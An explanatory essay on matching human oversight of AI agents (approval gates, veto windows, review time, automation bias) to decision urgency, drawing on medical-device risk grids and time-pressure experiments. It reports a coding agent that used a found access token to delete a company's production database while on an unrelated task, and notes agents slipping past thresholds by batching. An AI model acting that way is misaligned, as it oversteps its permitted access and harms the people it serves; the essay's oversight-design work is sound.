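# Matching human oversight of AI agents to the speed of their decisions

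## Why the speed of a decision changes who can check it

People oversee AI agents by approving, limiting, stopping or undoing what they do. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as running commands, sending orders or changing records, whereas a chatbot can suggest a command and leave the user to run it. Because an agent acts on its own, anyone who wants to check its actions has limited time. Some actions could wait a week for a person to check them, while others are worthless or harmful if they are delayed by a minute.

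### What one action looks like

Agents work in a loop. In the simplest version, described by Zhou, Chai and colleagues in *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a language model receives a view of the current state of its task, retrieves what it needs, plans, acts through a tool, observes the result and updates the plan. Ordinary software runs this loop, and developers use that software to cap the number of steps and the cost, and to add points where a person can intervene.

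Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent manages servers that customers rent in the company's cloud. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, the agent finds that a web application is slow because it is using too much memory. In a three-line message, the agent describes the problem, proposes restarting the application, and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. The message has Approve and Deny buttons below it, and the agent restarts the application only after an administrator presses Approve. In its other mode, the agent carries out this kind of restart immediately, and the administrator reads about it afterwards.

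### Four points at which a person can act

The reviewer is the person who can approve, refuse, stop or undo an agent's action. Microsoft's two buttons are an approval gate, where the agent must wait for approval before it acts. A veto window is a set period after which the agent acts unless someone has stopped it. The two look alike on a screen, but if the reviewer doesn't respond, the agent keeps waiting at an approval gate and acts once a veto window ends.

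A person can also use later review, which means checking finished actions, with the power to undo them or change the rules. Or the person can set an autonomy limit in advance. This limits what the agent may do without asking, for example to a certain amount, a certain rate or a list of permitted actions. The four options differ in the delay, attention and risk they involve.

People who use agents already mix these methods. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about the coding agents they work with. Of the survey respondents, 50.5% set limits in advance, 69.2% interrupt or redirect the agent while it works, and 52.3% check the result at the end. Some gave more than one answer, and 40.2% also let the agent run with little active monitoring. Interrupting works only if someone happens to be watching, so it is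 a looser check than a veto window, in which the software holds the action back for a known time.

Some forms of oversight don't work for irreversible actions. If an agent asks for approval only after taking such an action, the exchange is "notification rather than control", according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly concludes, from a legal perspective, that irreversible actions call for a way to intervene in real time, such as a confirmation prompt before the agent goes ahead.

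### A server agent and its four actions

An invented example is an agent that operates an online shop's servers, the kind of work Microsoft's agent does. Four of its actions differ in how much harm a mistake does and in how long the shop can wait for a person to check them. The limit on that wait is the decision window, which runs from when an action is proposed to when waiting longer would make the action useless or harmful.

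| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Harm if the action is a mistake | Decision window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old backups | No | The shop loses copies it may need later | Days |
| Restart a server | Yes | A short interruption | Some minutes |
| Block traffic in a suspected attack | Yes | Lost sales while the block stands | 2 minutes |
| Switch the customer database to a standby copy | Not fully | Recent orders may vanish for good | 5 minutes |

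When a flood of requests that looks like an attack threatens to overwhelm the shop, the agent can refuse all traffic from the addresses that seem to be sending them. But real customers may share those addresses, and the flood may even consist of real customers if the shop has just started a sale. When the main database is failing, the agent can switch to a standby copy. The copy usually runs slightly behind the original, so any order that had not reached it before the switch may be lost.

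How serious an action is and how urgent it is vary separately here, so both need grading. Deleting backups is serious but can wait. Blocking traffic is urgent, and the shop can lift the block at any time. Medical device regulators similarly place software on a two-way grid before deciding how strictly to treat it.

The decision window depends on the situation, not on how fast the agent works. In April 2026, for example, a coding agent wiped the database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, in nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database: the agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent a deletion command, which Railway's programming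 interface carried out immediately. If a person had deleted the same data through Railway's website, the company would have held the deletion for 48 hours.

The deletion took nine seconds, though nobody needed it done even that week. There could have been as much time as needed to check the decision, but the interface allowed none. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs, which in effect creates a veto window. The OECD's summary also mentions significant data loss, but Railway recovered the database, and Abdelwahab reports that the customer has all its data back.

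### Review time, catch rate and automation bias

Review time is the time a reviewer spends judging one action, not counting the wait before the reviewer starts. A check before the action is possible only if

wait before the reviewer starts + review time ≤ decision window.

Suppose the shop's engineer needs three minutes to reach a screen. The window for the database switch is five minutes, which leaves the engineer two minutes to judge it. The suspected attack has a window of only two minutes, which closes before the engineer reaches the screen.

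The same sum applies to escalation, which means passing a case from the agent, or from one reviewer, to someone with more time, skill or authority. Zhou and colleagues list common triggers, such as sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence in the agent. Each handover adds another wait within the same window, so a second opinion that does no harm in the case of the backups may take too long in the case of the database.

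A check that can be completed in the time available can still be a bad one. The catch rate, the share of wrong or dangerous actions that a reviewer stops, measures its quality. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes measuring this rate by planting known-bad requests in the reviewers' queue and counting how many they notice. The share of requests that reviewers approve is much easier to collect but far less informative. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts, a figure that Salerno and colleagues cite from earlier work. Careful users supervising a very good agent could produce that rate, but so could users who have stopped reading the prompts. In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

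One well-studied reason for a low catch rate is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated aids. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, separates two kinds of error that result. People make a commission error when they follow an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. They make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

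Skitka tested how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce, and how often they follow its wrong instructions. In eight simulated flights, 80 students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. They had 100 events to respond to across the flights, and half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid stayed silent on six events, of which students with the aid missed 2.44 on average and students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions, although they knew that the aid could be wrong and the other instruments were always right.

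The students with the aid did better overall than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%, so blind faith in it does not explain their errors very well. The participants were students at a simulator rather than engineers on duty, and the exact rates would surely differ for the shop.

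Commission and omission errors call for different defences. An engineer who approves a traffic block because the agent labelled the traffic an attack may be making a commission error, and checking the evidence more carefully could prevent it. An engineer who misses a real attack because the agent raised no alarm is making an omission error. An approval gate can't prevent that error, because it applies only when the agent proposes something.

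### Why urgent decisions are the hard ones

The less time there is to check a decision, the more the choice of reviewer depends on who is available rather than who is best qualified. For the backups, the shop can wait for whoever knows them best, even if that person is away until Thursday. For the database, it can choose only from people already on duty and near a screen. For the traffic block, the reviewer probably has to be watching when the alarm comes. No one can review an action with a window of a few seconds, so only limits that someone set beforehand can apply.

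The decisions that must be made quickly are often the ones that need the most judgment. Before approving the database switch, the engineer ought to know whether the main database is likely to recover by itself, how far behind the standby copy is, and how many orders it is missing. Without time pressure, someone might spend an hour on these questions. The decision about the backups needs perhaps ten minutes' thought but can wait for days. There are exceptions, such as a restart, which is fairly urgent even though a mistake would do little harm. But emergencies tend to combine high stakes, incomplete evidence and an unfamiliar situation.

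Some proposals for using agents would concentrate these cases further. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses the software developer Boris Tane's suggestion that agents answer server alerts first and call a person only for something "genuinely novel". This would spare engineers many pointless night calls, but every call they did receive would be a strange one, and they would have less recent practice with ordinary ones.

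Time pressure can also make reviewers less careful. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% of respondents watch an agent more closely when the work is important or risky. But one interviewee with three hours to deliver said, "I'm not going to read anything". A reviewer facing a serious and urgent decision therefore has reason to check more closely but is under pressure to check less. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that reviews can get worse when requests come too often or under time pressure. The interviews concern delivery deadlines measured in hours, so they cannot show how much a reviewer's judgment suffers when the limit is two minutes.

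Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that agents generate intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. The usual remedy for a missed mistake is to stop the system and restore the earlier state, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that this may be impossible after an irreversible action. The shop can lift a mistaken traffic block after ten minutes and lose ten minutes of sales, but it cannot recover orders that disappear in a database switch.

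### What medicine, trading and the military can teach

Medicine, securities trading and air defence faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Emergency departments sort patients by how soon they need treatment, and hospital software interrupts doctors with warnings while they are prescribing. Securities firms send orders to market in far less than a second, so they and the exchanges have had to set limits and halts in advance. Air-defence crews supervise systems that can select and engage a target in less time than a person needs to study it. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm, and to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions.

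These fields' findings about people should carry over fairly well, since two minutes is as short for an engineer as for a nurse, but their findings about machines carry over less well because most of their systems do narrow tasks. A drug-warning system, for example, compares a prescription with a list of known dangers. Microsoft's agent can run any command that Azure's command-line tool accepts, so a reviewer cannot learn a short list of things it might ask to do. The agent may also respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and extra capacity in another, which Microsoft presents as an advantage over fixed scripts.

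The staff also differ in their training. Doctors, traders and air-defence crews train for their roles, while many people who now run servers through agents have little experience of servers, as Abdelwahab notes of Railway's customers. But lack of training is only part of the problem with agents, because trained people can also trust automation too much. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from a Georgetown University research centre, adds that interface design contributes to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots.

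Trading systems and AI agents differ most in how they can go wrong. A trading firm knows that runaway losses are a danger, so it can halt its system at a certain loss. Mitchell and colleagues argue that no one can list every possible sequence of an agent's actions and failures in advance, because agents are meant to work without step-by-step instructions. For example, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was working on an unrelated problem.

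## Grade each decision by its consequences and its urgency

An agent's owner can grade the kinds of action it may take, even though nobody can list every way it might fail. In 2014, medical device regulators published a scheme that grades software by what people will do with its output and how ill the patients are, without predicting each mistake the software could make.

### The regulators' grid

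The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014, document N12) covers software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device, such as a phone app that calculates insulin doses. Two facts about a program's intended use determine its category.

One factor is how much the program's information matters to a decision about a patient. Software treats or diagnoses if someone will act on its output immediately or soon. It drives clinical management if its output guides the next test or treatment, for example by picking up early signs of a disease. It informs clinical management if its output won't trigger action in the near term, as when a program stores old blood pressure readings for a doctor to look at later.

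The other factor is the patient's situation. In a critical situation, accurate or timely action is vital to prevent death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. A serious situation typically involves a disease that progresses at a moderate pace and is often curable. A non-serious situation involves a disease that progresses slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment.

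| Use of the information | Non-serious situation | Serious situation | Critical situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform management | I | I | II |
| Drive management | I | II | III |
| Treat or diagnose | II | III | IV |

Category IV has the highest impact. If each scale in the grid runs from 1 to 3, the category is the sum of the two scores minus 2. The one exception is when both scores are 1, where the formula would give 0 and IMDRF assigns Category I. A step on one scale therefore counts as much as a step on the other, and different kinds of software can share a category. Category II includes software that treats a minor condition and software that only informs doctors about a critical one.

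If a program can be used in several situations, the highest category applies to all of them. IMDRF also treats a serious situation as critical when the users are lay people without support from specialists.

### How urgency enters the grid

The grid accounts for urgency in its definitions of the patient's situation, not on a separate scale for time. IMDRF says critical conditions are sometimes time critical in a way that "could affect the user's ability to reflect on the output information". Treatment for serious conditions normally isn't time critical, which matters to IMDRF because the user then has "an ability to detect erroneous recommendations".

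A fast disease is dangerous because it leaves less time to correct a mistake and makes the mistake harder to notice. Two equally accurate programs can still differ in risk if the users of only one have time to think about its output.

But because urgency and severity share a scale, the category doesn't separate them. Software that distinguishes between two types of acute stroke is in Category IV, and the right treatment depends on a fast answer. Software that decides whether a skin lesion is malignant is also in Category IV. IMDRF puts it there because the disease may be life-threatening and "may be time sensitive", but a dermatologist, unlike a stroke team, can usually examine the patient again or take a biopsy before starting treatment.

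IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), or N81, has a separate heading for timing. Under it, manufacturers describe whether the software comes early, midway or late in a patient's care, and consider whether the user has "adequate time to review the basis for the information". N81 supplements the 2014 document without replacing it. It also covers software inside hardware devices, but it assigns no categories.

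N81 also distinguishes four degrees of autonomy. Non-autonomous software gives a person something to consider. Supervised software can affect care without approval, but a person watches it and can stop it. Conditionally autonomous software operates without human involvement only in certain cases, and fully autonomous software does so in all cases.

One of N81's worked examples is a program that searches health records for adults with prediabetes. IMDRF considers its risks lower than they might be in an urgent use because clinicians have time to review the patients it flags. However, the program shows them only patients who score above a threshold, so more time would not help them catch a patient it wrongly left out. Skitka's students made the same kind of omission error when their aid gave no alert.

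### When a doctor has no time to check

In the United States, how much time a doctor has can decide whether the law treats a program as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some software that advises health professionals if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't rely primarily on the software.

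The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance it issued on 29 January. In the FDA's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion because the professional is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis". The agency adds, citing a 2004 paper by Cummings, that automation bias increases in urgent situations. Software that fails the criterion comes under the FDA's device rules rather than being banned, so the agency can examine it in advance if the doctor won't have time to check its advice.

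The guidance illustrates this with pairs of programs. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It does intend to oversee the same kind of program if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA is also lenient toward software that recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain, but not for acute back pain after an injury, where the patient may need immediate treatment.

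This policy predates the 2026 guidance, but the FDA has changed where it fits in the criteria. The 2022 version placed time under the third criterion, which concerns the kind of advice that software gives. That criterion required software to be "not intended to support time-critical decision-making", as quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. According to the law firm Covington, critics objected that the law contains no such condition. On 6 January 2026, the FDA moved the point to the fourth criterion, along with its discussion of automation bias. The National Law Review noted that a reference to time-critical decisions remained under the third criterion, perhaps by oversight, and the 29 January version deleted a reference of this kind.

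Covington and Hardian Health both conclude that the FDA's overall position has not changed. But the new reasoning is more useful for designing oversight, because it makes the exemption depend on whether a person has time to check, which an organisation can measure.

### Nobody has defined "time-critical"

The FDA has never explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Covington lists this among the questions the guidance left open in 2022 and again in January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) raise the same problem about the 24-hour example in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. A prediction for the next day needs review and a prediction of "future" events doesn't, but a manufacturer whose program predicts events a week or a month ahead can't tell whether it needs review.

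Regulators' examples conflict on what counts as time-critical. IMDRF puts an app that calculates mealtime insulin doses in Category II because the condition is "not normally expected to be time critical". The FDA describes an app in nearly the same words and concludes that it "supports time-critical decision-making". IMDRF is considering whether a delay would lead to death or lasting harm, while the FDA may be thinking of a person who is about to eat. Neither says how many minutes or hours make a decision time-critical.

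The FDA's treatment of stroke is also puzzling. Its guidance says that software that tells two types of stroke apart from a scan fails the first three criteria, but doesn't say whether it meets the fourth. Readers are supposed to assume that software meets any criterion an example leaves out. Taken literally, the guidance therefore implies that doctors have time to review this software's reasoning, although IMDRF used the same task as an example of urgency.

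An organisation that runs an agent can avoid this problem by defining "time-critical" relative to a reviewer. An action is time-critical for a reviewer who can't finish a review within the decision window. The same action can therefore be time-critical at three in the morning but not at noon, when an engineer is already at a screen.

### What has to change for agents

IMDRF wrote its grid for medical products, so it has to be adapted for a server agent, starting with the unit being graded. IMDRF grades a whole product at the highest category that its intended use allows. Under that rule, an agent that can run almost any command would always be in the top category, and the shop would have to treat a restart like a database switch. It makes more sense to grade each kind of action separately. IMDRF's 2025 document similarly recommends that manufacturers assess each function separately when a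 product has several medical functions.

The information scale is hard to apply to agents for a different reason. The 2014 document excludes software that drives a hardware medical device, and its scale measures how strongly information influences a person who then acts. Because an agent takes the action itself, all four of the shop's actions would fall in the "treat or diagnose" row or beyond it, and the rows would not separate them.

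The FDA has considered extending the scale to software that acts. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance, and was open for comment until October. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring such devices to market, describes a grid with two scales. The activity scale runs from general information, through information that directs a person to act, to action under a clinician's supervision and then fully autonomous action. The consequences scale runs from limited to severe. An AI system that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is therefore less risky than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, although both act without a doctor.

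This grid is closer to what an agent's owner needs, but the activity scale has a drawback for choosing oversight because it measures how independently the agent acts, which is what the shop is trying to decide. If an approval gate lowered the database switch's grade, someone could cite the low grade as a reason to remove the gate. IMDRF avoids this circularity by having manufacturers categorise risk before they add safeguards. The shop can likewise grade each action as if nobody were going to check it.

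Urgency also needs its own scale because, when people supervise an agent, a more severe action deserves a longer and better check, while a more urgent one leaves less time for any check. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the FDA's two scales but asks for the consequences scale to reflect clinical urgency, which would combine severity and urgency again. That might do little damage in regulation, where the response to either problem is to demand more evidence about the product.

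If the shop added its harm and urgency scores together, it would lose track of how much review each decision needs. Suppose harm is scored from 1 to 3, and urgency is 1 for a window of days, 2 for hours and 3 for minutes. Deleting backups scores 3 for harm and 1 for urgency, while restarting a server scores 1 for harm and 3 for urgency. Both total 4, although the deletion needs a slow, careful review and the restart could probably go ahead with hardly any.

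### How bad, how reversible, how soon

To grade an action, the shop needs separate answers about the size of the harm, the chance of undoing it and the time available.

When grading the size of the harm, it helps to assume that the agent is wrong. There is no broad agreement on how to estimate the probability that software will fail, so IMDRF suggests setting it to 1 and working out the consequences. This also stops a good record from lowering an action's grade. Even if an agent has deleted the right backups a hundred times, a wrong deletion would do just as much harm.

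Doing nothing can be a mistake as well. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes this argument about medical advice, where sending a healthy person to hospital and failing to send a sick one both cause harm. For the database switch, the shop can compare the two mistakes directly. Suppose it takes 20 orders a minute. If the standby copy is 30 seconds behind, switching loses 10 orders, and if it is half an hour behind, switching loses 600. Not switching loses 20 orders for every minute that the main database is down. If an order that vanishes after the customer has paid is *k* times as bad as an order that the shop never received, switching is better when

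expected outage > *k* × delay of the standby copy.

The number of orders per minute cancels out. With *k* = 5 and a copy that is 30 seconds behind, the switch is worthwhile for any outage longer than two and a half minutes. If the copy is half an hour behind, the outage would have to last more than two and a half hours. So the same command can be a minor repair or a serious loss, depending on the copy's delay, which the agent can read from the system. The shop should probably set a limit on that delay and give the switch one grade below the limit and another above it.

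Reversibility is a matter of degree too. If a traffic block shuts out a quarter of real customers, the shop loses 5 orders a minute. That adds up to 50 orders if someone lifts the block after ten minutes and 2,400 if nobody looks for eight hours. An action counts as reversible only if someone will notice the mistake while undoing it still helps. Deleting a backup fails this test because the shop may not discover the mistake until it needs the copy months later.

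The decision window is the time available to make a decision. The shop should record it as a number and give the reason for the deadline, because some deadlines turn out not to be real when a person examines them.

### Real deadlines and self-made ones

An agent works quickly and asks for its next step as soon as it finishes the last one, which can make an ordinary request feel urgent. To check whether a request is urgent, the reviewer can imagine that the agent stops now. If something outside the agent's task would get worse, the deadline is real, and the decision window ends when the damage begins. If the agent would only finish later, the deadline comes from the agent's pace and the reviewer can ignore it.

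The attack on the shop passes this test because the flood of requests will overwhelm the servers in about two minutes whether or not the agent is running. The deletion of PocketOS's database fails it because the deletion could have waited.

A real deadline may not justify the agent's proposed action. Suppose the disk that holds the shop's backups will be full in ten minutes, and the agent asks to delete the oldest ones. Renting more storage would solve the problem just as well, and the shop could cancel it next month. The ten-minute deadline is only for making room on the disk, so the shop can still take days to decide whether to delete any backups.

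Some deadlines exist only because of what the agent did earlier. If an agent takes the database offline to reorganise it and then asks permission for the risky second step, the shop loses 20 orders for every minute the reviewer spends deciding. The shop should instead grade the whole sequence as one action and review it before the first step, when there is no hurry. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper similarly considers how a realistic conversation develops, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into advice about what the patient should do.

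People create deadlines too. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had three hours to deliver, and missing that deadline would have had real consequences, but a manager could have moved it. A deadline like this should affect the grade only if missing it would be worse than the mistake a proper review might catch.

The reviewer needs an independent measurement to check the agent's deadline, such as a graph of server load or the database's error count. An agent that has misread a sale as an attack will also be wrong about how soon the servers will fail.

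### The four actions, graded

| Action | Harm if it is a mistake | Can the shop undo it? | Decision window | Where the deadline comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old backups | High: the shop may be unable to recover from a later failure | No | Days | Usually the agent's own schedule |
| Restart a server | Low: about 20 orders for a minute of downtime | Yes, within a minute or so | Some minutes | Customers are waiting for slow pages |
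| Block traffic in a suspected attack | Medium: 5 orders for each minute it stands | Yes, except for the sales already lost | 2 minutes | The flood of requests |
| Switch the customer database to a standby copy | From 10 orders to 600 or more, depending on the copy's delay | Not fully | 5 minutes | The main database is failing |

Deleting backups has the worst grades for harm and reversibility, but it is easy to supervise because the deadline is distant and usually not real. The harm from a traffic block depends mostly on how soon someone reviews it. The database switch is the hardest case because its harm may be large and partly permanent, and its deadline is real.

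The shop's engineers should assign these grades in advance, when they have time to work through disagreements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains that the FDA's scales lack clear criteria, so manufacturers may describe similar products differently, and it asks for worked examples. Two engineers could easily disagree in the same way about whether losing 50 orders is a low or a medium harm. If they grade a dozen past actions separately and then compare their grades, they will find out where their definitions are vague.

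Sharp boundaries between grades can also weaken oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that manufacturers will design products around the category lines rather than the actual risk. An agent could also cross a boundary in small steps without intending to evade it. If deleting more than ten backups at once requires a stricter check, an agent that works through a long list in batches of ten will never trigger it. The grade should therefore depend on the total over a day or a week.

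The table will also never be complete, because the agent can run commands that nobody has thought of. A cautious default is to treat any ungraded action as harmful and irreversible until an engineer has graded it. In an emergency, this can delay the best response if nobody has graded it yet. Grades also go out of date. IMDRF expects manufacturers to reconsider a program's category when its intended use changes, and the shop likewise needs to reconsider its grades whenever it gives the agent a new tool or moves the standby copy to a slower connection.

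## Find out how well reviewers judge in a hurry

The shop's engineer takes three minutes to reach a screen, which leaves two minutes to judge the database switch. Whether that check is worth making depends on how many wrong switches the engineer would stop in that time and how many good ones the engineer would refuse. The FDA says that automation bias increases in urgent situations. Researchers have tested claims like this by giving people AI advice under time pressure, and their results seem to conflict. People in a hurry accepted more of the advice in some experiments and kept their own first answer in others.

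### When hurried people accept more advice

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2020) gives the most direct measurement of how much a few extra seconds help. In the study, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. They practised on 15 students and then judged 36 more, with an AI's prediction on the screen from the start. For eight of the 36, the researchers reversed a correct prediction, choosing cases where the workers knew enough to notice. The time limit was 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student.

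The workers rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The rejection rate rose by about one percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8. For the other students, the workers disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time at every time limit, so extra time did not simply make them more likely to disagree.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters when the AI's advice appears. In each puzzle, participants worked through a list of rules to choose a medicine for an imaginary alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some people saw the recommendation with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw it and could change their answer.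 In the main comparison, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either without a timer or with a timer and a suggested time of 60 seconds per puzzle and 20 seconds for reconsidering.

| When the advice appeared | Bad advice followed, without → with timer | Accuracy score, without → with timer | Seconds per puzzle, without → with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | 41% → 59% | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 |
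| After a first answer | 36% → 44% | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 |
| Never | – | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 |

"Bad advice" here includes the second-best medicines. The rise from 41% to 59% is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008), but the rise from 36% to 44% could be. Accuracy hardly fell in either group that received advice, because the advice was usually good and following it saved time.

An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, found no clear effect of the timer. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without it. People who saw the advice first followed bad advice 56% of the time with the timer and 51% without it (p = 0.13). The difference was unclear probably because people who had worked against the timer kept hurrying after it disappeared.

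Experienced professionals also rely more on AI when time is short. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, and two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate beside each image. Half of the images in each round came with a 10-second countdown. The researchers measured reliance as

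reliance = |final − own| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − own|),

where "own" is the expert's estimate from two weeks earlier. The result is 0 for someone who ignores the AI and 1 for someone who adopts its figure.

Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017), an increase of about half the standard deviation of the experts' individual changes. In practice, the shift is small. If an expert's own estimate was 20% and the AI's was 40%, the final answer would be 29.6% without the countdown and 30.8% with it.

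Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 19 of 280 cases without the countdown and in the same number with it. A judgment counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for a DNA test. In the overturned cases, the average error was 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that hurry made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. However, 19 cases are few, and the errors varied so widely that the difference could be chance. Hurried experts with the AI were still more accurate than unhurried experts without it, with average errors of 12.2 and 13.6 points.

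### When hurried people keep their first answer

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found the opposite pattern. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to weigh its suggestion. Participants solved spatial puzzles and estimated counts, giving a first answer without help and then a final answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. The researchers limited the time for each step separately. In general, participants tended to keep their first answers, and the effect of limiting the time for the first answer depended on the task.

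Medical providers also kept most of their first answers in an experiment on emergency care. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers 12 simulated cases based on real injured children. For each case, the providers decided whether the patient needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed a neurosurgical intervention. A recorded voice described the case for 73 to 108 seconds, and the providers had until 30 seconds after it finished to answer.

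The providers sometimes had no support, sometimes a display that organised the patient's information as it arrived, and sometimes a display that also made recommendations at the end, a quarter of them deliberately wrong. The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with recommendations as with no support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Organised information alone had no clear effect (odds ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.98).

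Many providers had chosen an answer before the system's recommendation appeared. In 103 of the 306 decisions for which the system had a correct recommendation, they had already answered and moved on. When a correct recommendation appeared in time, providers had already chosen a wrong answer in 66 decisions, and they corrected only 15 of them. When a wrong recommendation appeared, they had already chosen the correct answer in 31 decisions and abandoned it in only two. Keeping their first answers protected them from bad advice but also made good advice less useful. The experiment can't show that hurry was the cause, because every case had a time limit and experienced doctors might keep their first answers even with much more time.

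### Do people stick to whatever came first?

Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that the conflicting results may both come from anchoring, in which people start from an initial answer and adjust it until it seems good enough. Adjusting takes effort, and a deadline cuts it short, so people in a hurry stay closer to where they started. Rastogi's participants started from the AI's prediction, while Cao's started from their own answers.

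Swaroop and colleagues used both orders in the alien experiment, so it can test whether people in a hurry simply stick to whatever came first. If they do, the timer should have made them follow bad advice more when it came with the puzzle and less when it came after their own answer. With the timer, people did follow bad advice more when it came with the puzzle, but they also followed it slightly more when it came after their own answer.

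The way the researchers counted may explain some of that rise, because they included every final answer that matched bad advice, even if the person would have made the same mistake alone. People without advice made many more mistakes under the timer, so some of the hurried participants probably made the AI's mistake independently. People may also be more willing to give up a first answer they know they rushed.

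The pathology experiment is harder to reconcile with a literal reading. The experts made their own estimates first, two weeks earlier, yet those estimates had less influence under the countdown. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the weight of the expert's own figure fell from 0.57 to 0.50, and the weight of the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48. An earlier analysis of the same experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), looked at cases where the expert and the AI had erred in the same direction. The researchers expected hurry to strengthen the experts' preference for advice that resembled their own earlier mistakes, but the preference weakened.

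After two weeks, though, the experts had probably forgotten most of their figures, and the AI's figure was on the screen while they looked at the image. So it seems more likely that people in a hurry stay close to the first answer they come across while making the current decision. This fits most of the results, but order is not the only influence. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on external tools "robust". One of the studies it cites, *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), found mixed effects when people sorted spam reviews from genuine ones. Whether pressure made people use the AI's advice more depended on the explanation that came with it.

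### The order in which a reviewer sees things

The message from Microsoft's agent describes a problem and immediately proposes a restart, so a hurried administrator sees the agent's answer before forming their own. For the database switch, the shop could instead show the engineer the state of the main database and how far the standby copy lags behind it, ask whether they would switch, and only then reveal the agent's proposal.

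In the alien experiment, people under the timer who answered before seeing the advice took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. They followed bad advice 44% of the time, compared with 59% for people who saw the advice at once. Overall accuracy was about the same, which suggests that the first group also made less use of good advice. Holding back the proposal therefore makes most sense where approving a wrong action does much more harm than refusing a good one, as with the database switch when the standby copy is far behind. The shop can probably show the proposal at once for the traffic block, which has a window of two minutes and is easy to lift.

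The agent can still help from the start by collecting evidence. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read seven documents and write an essay on whether a city should accept a company's offer over polluted water. A chatbot that could answer questions about the documents was available early, throughout, late or never. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot only for the first third scored 3.80 on average, and people without it scored 2.75. With 30 minutes, people who began without the chatbot tended to do better. The chatbot reported the documents accurately, so the experiment measured help with reading and provides little evidence about how well people notice an AI's mistakes. Still, it suggests that a hurried engineer should have the agent's summary of the logs immediately, even if the agent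 gives its conclusion later.

Asking for the engineer's own judgment too early also has a drawback. In the trauma experiment, providers gave about half of their first answers before hearing the findings of the physical examination, and they rarely changed those answers. The shop should ask for a first judgment only after the most important figures are on the screen.

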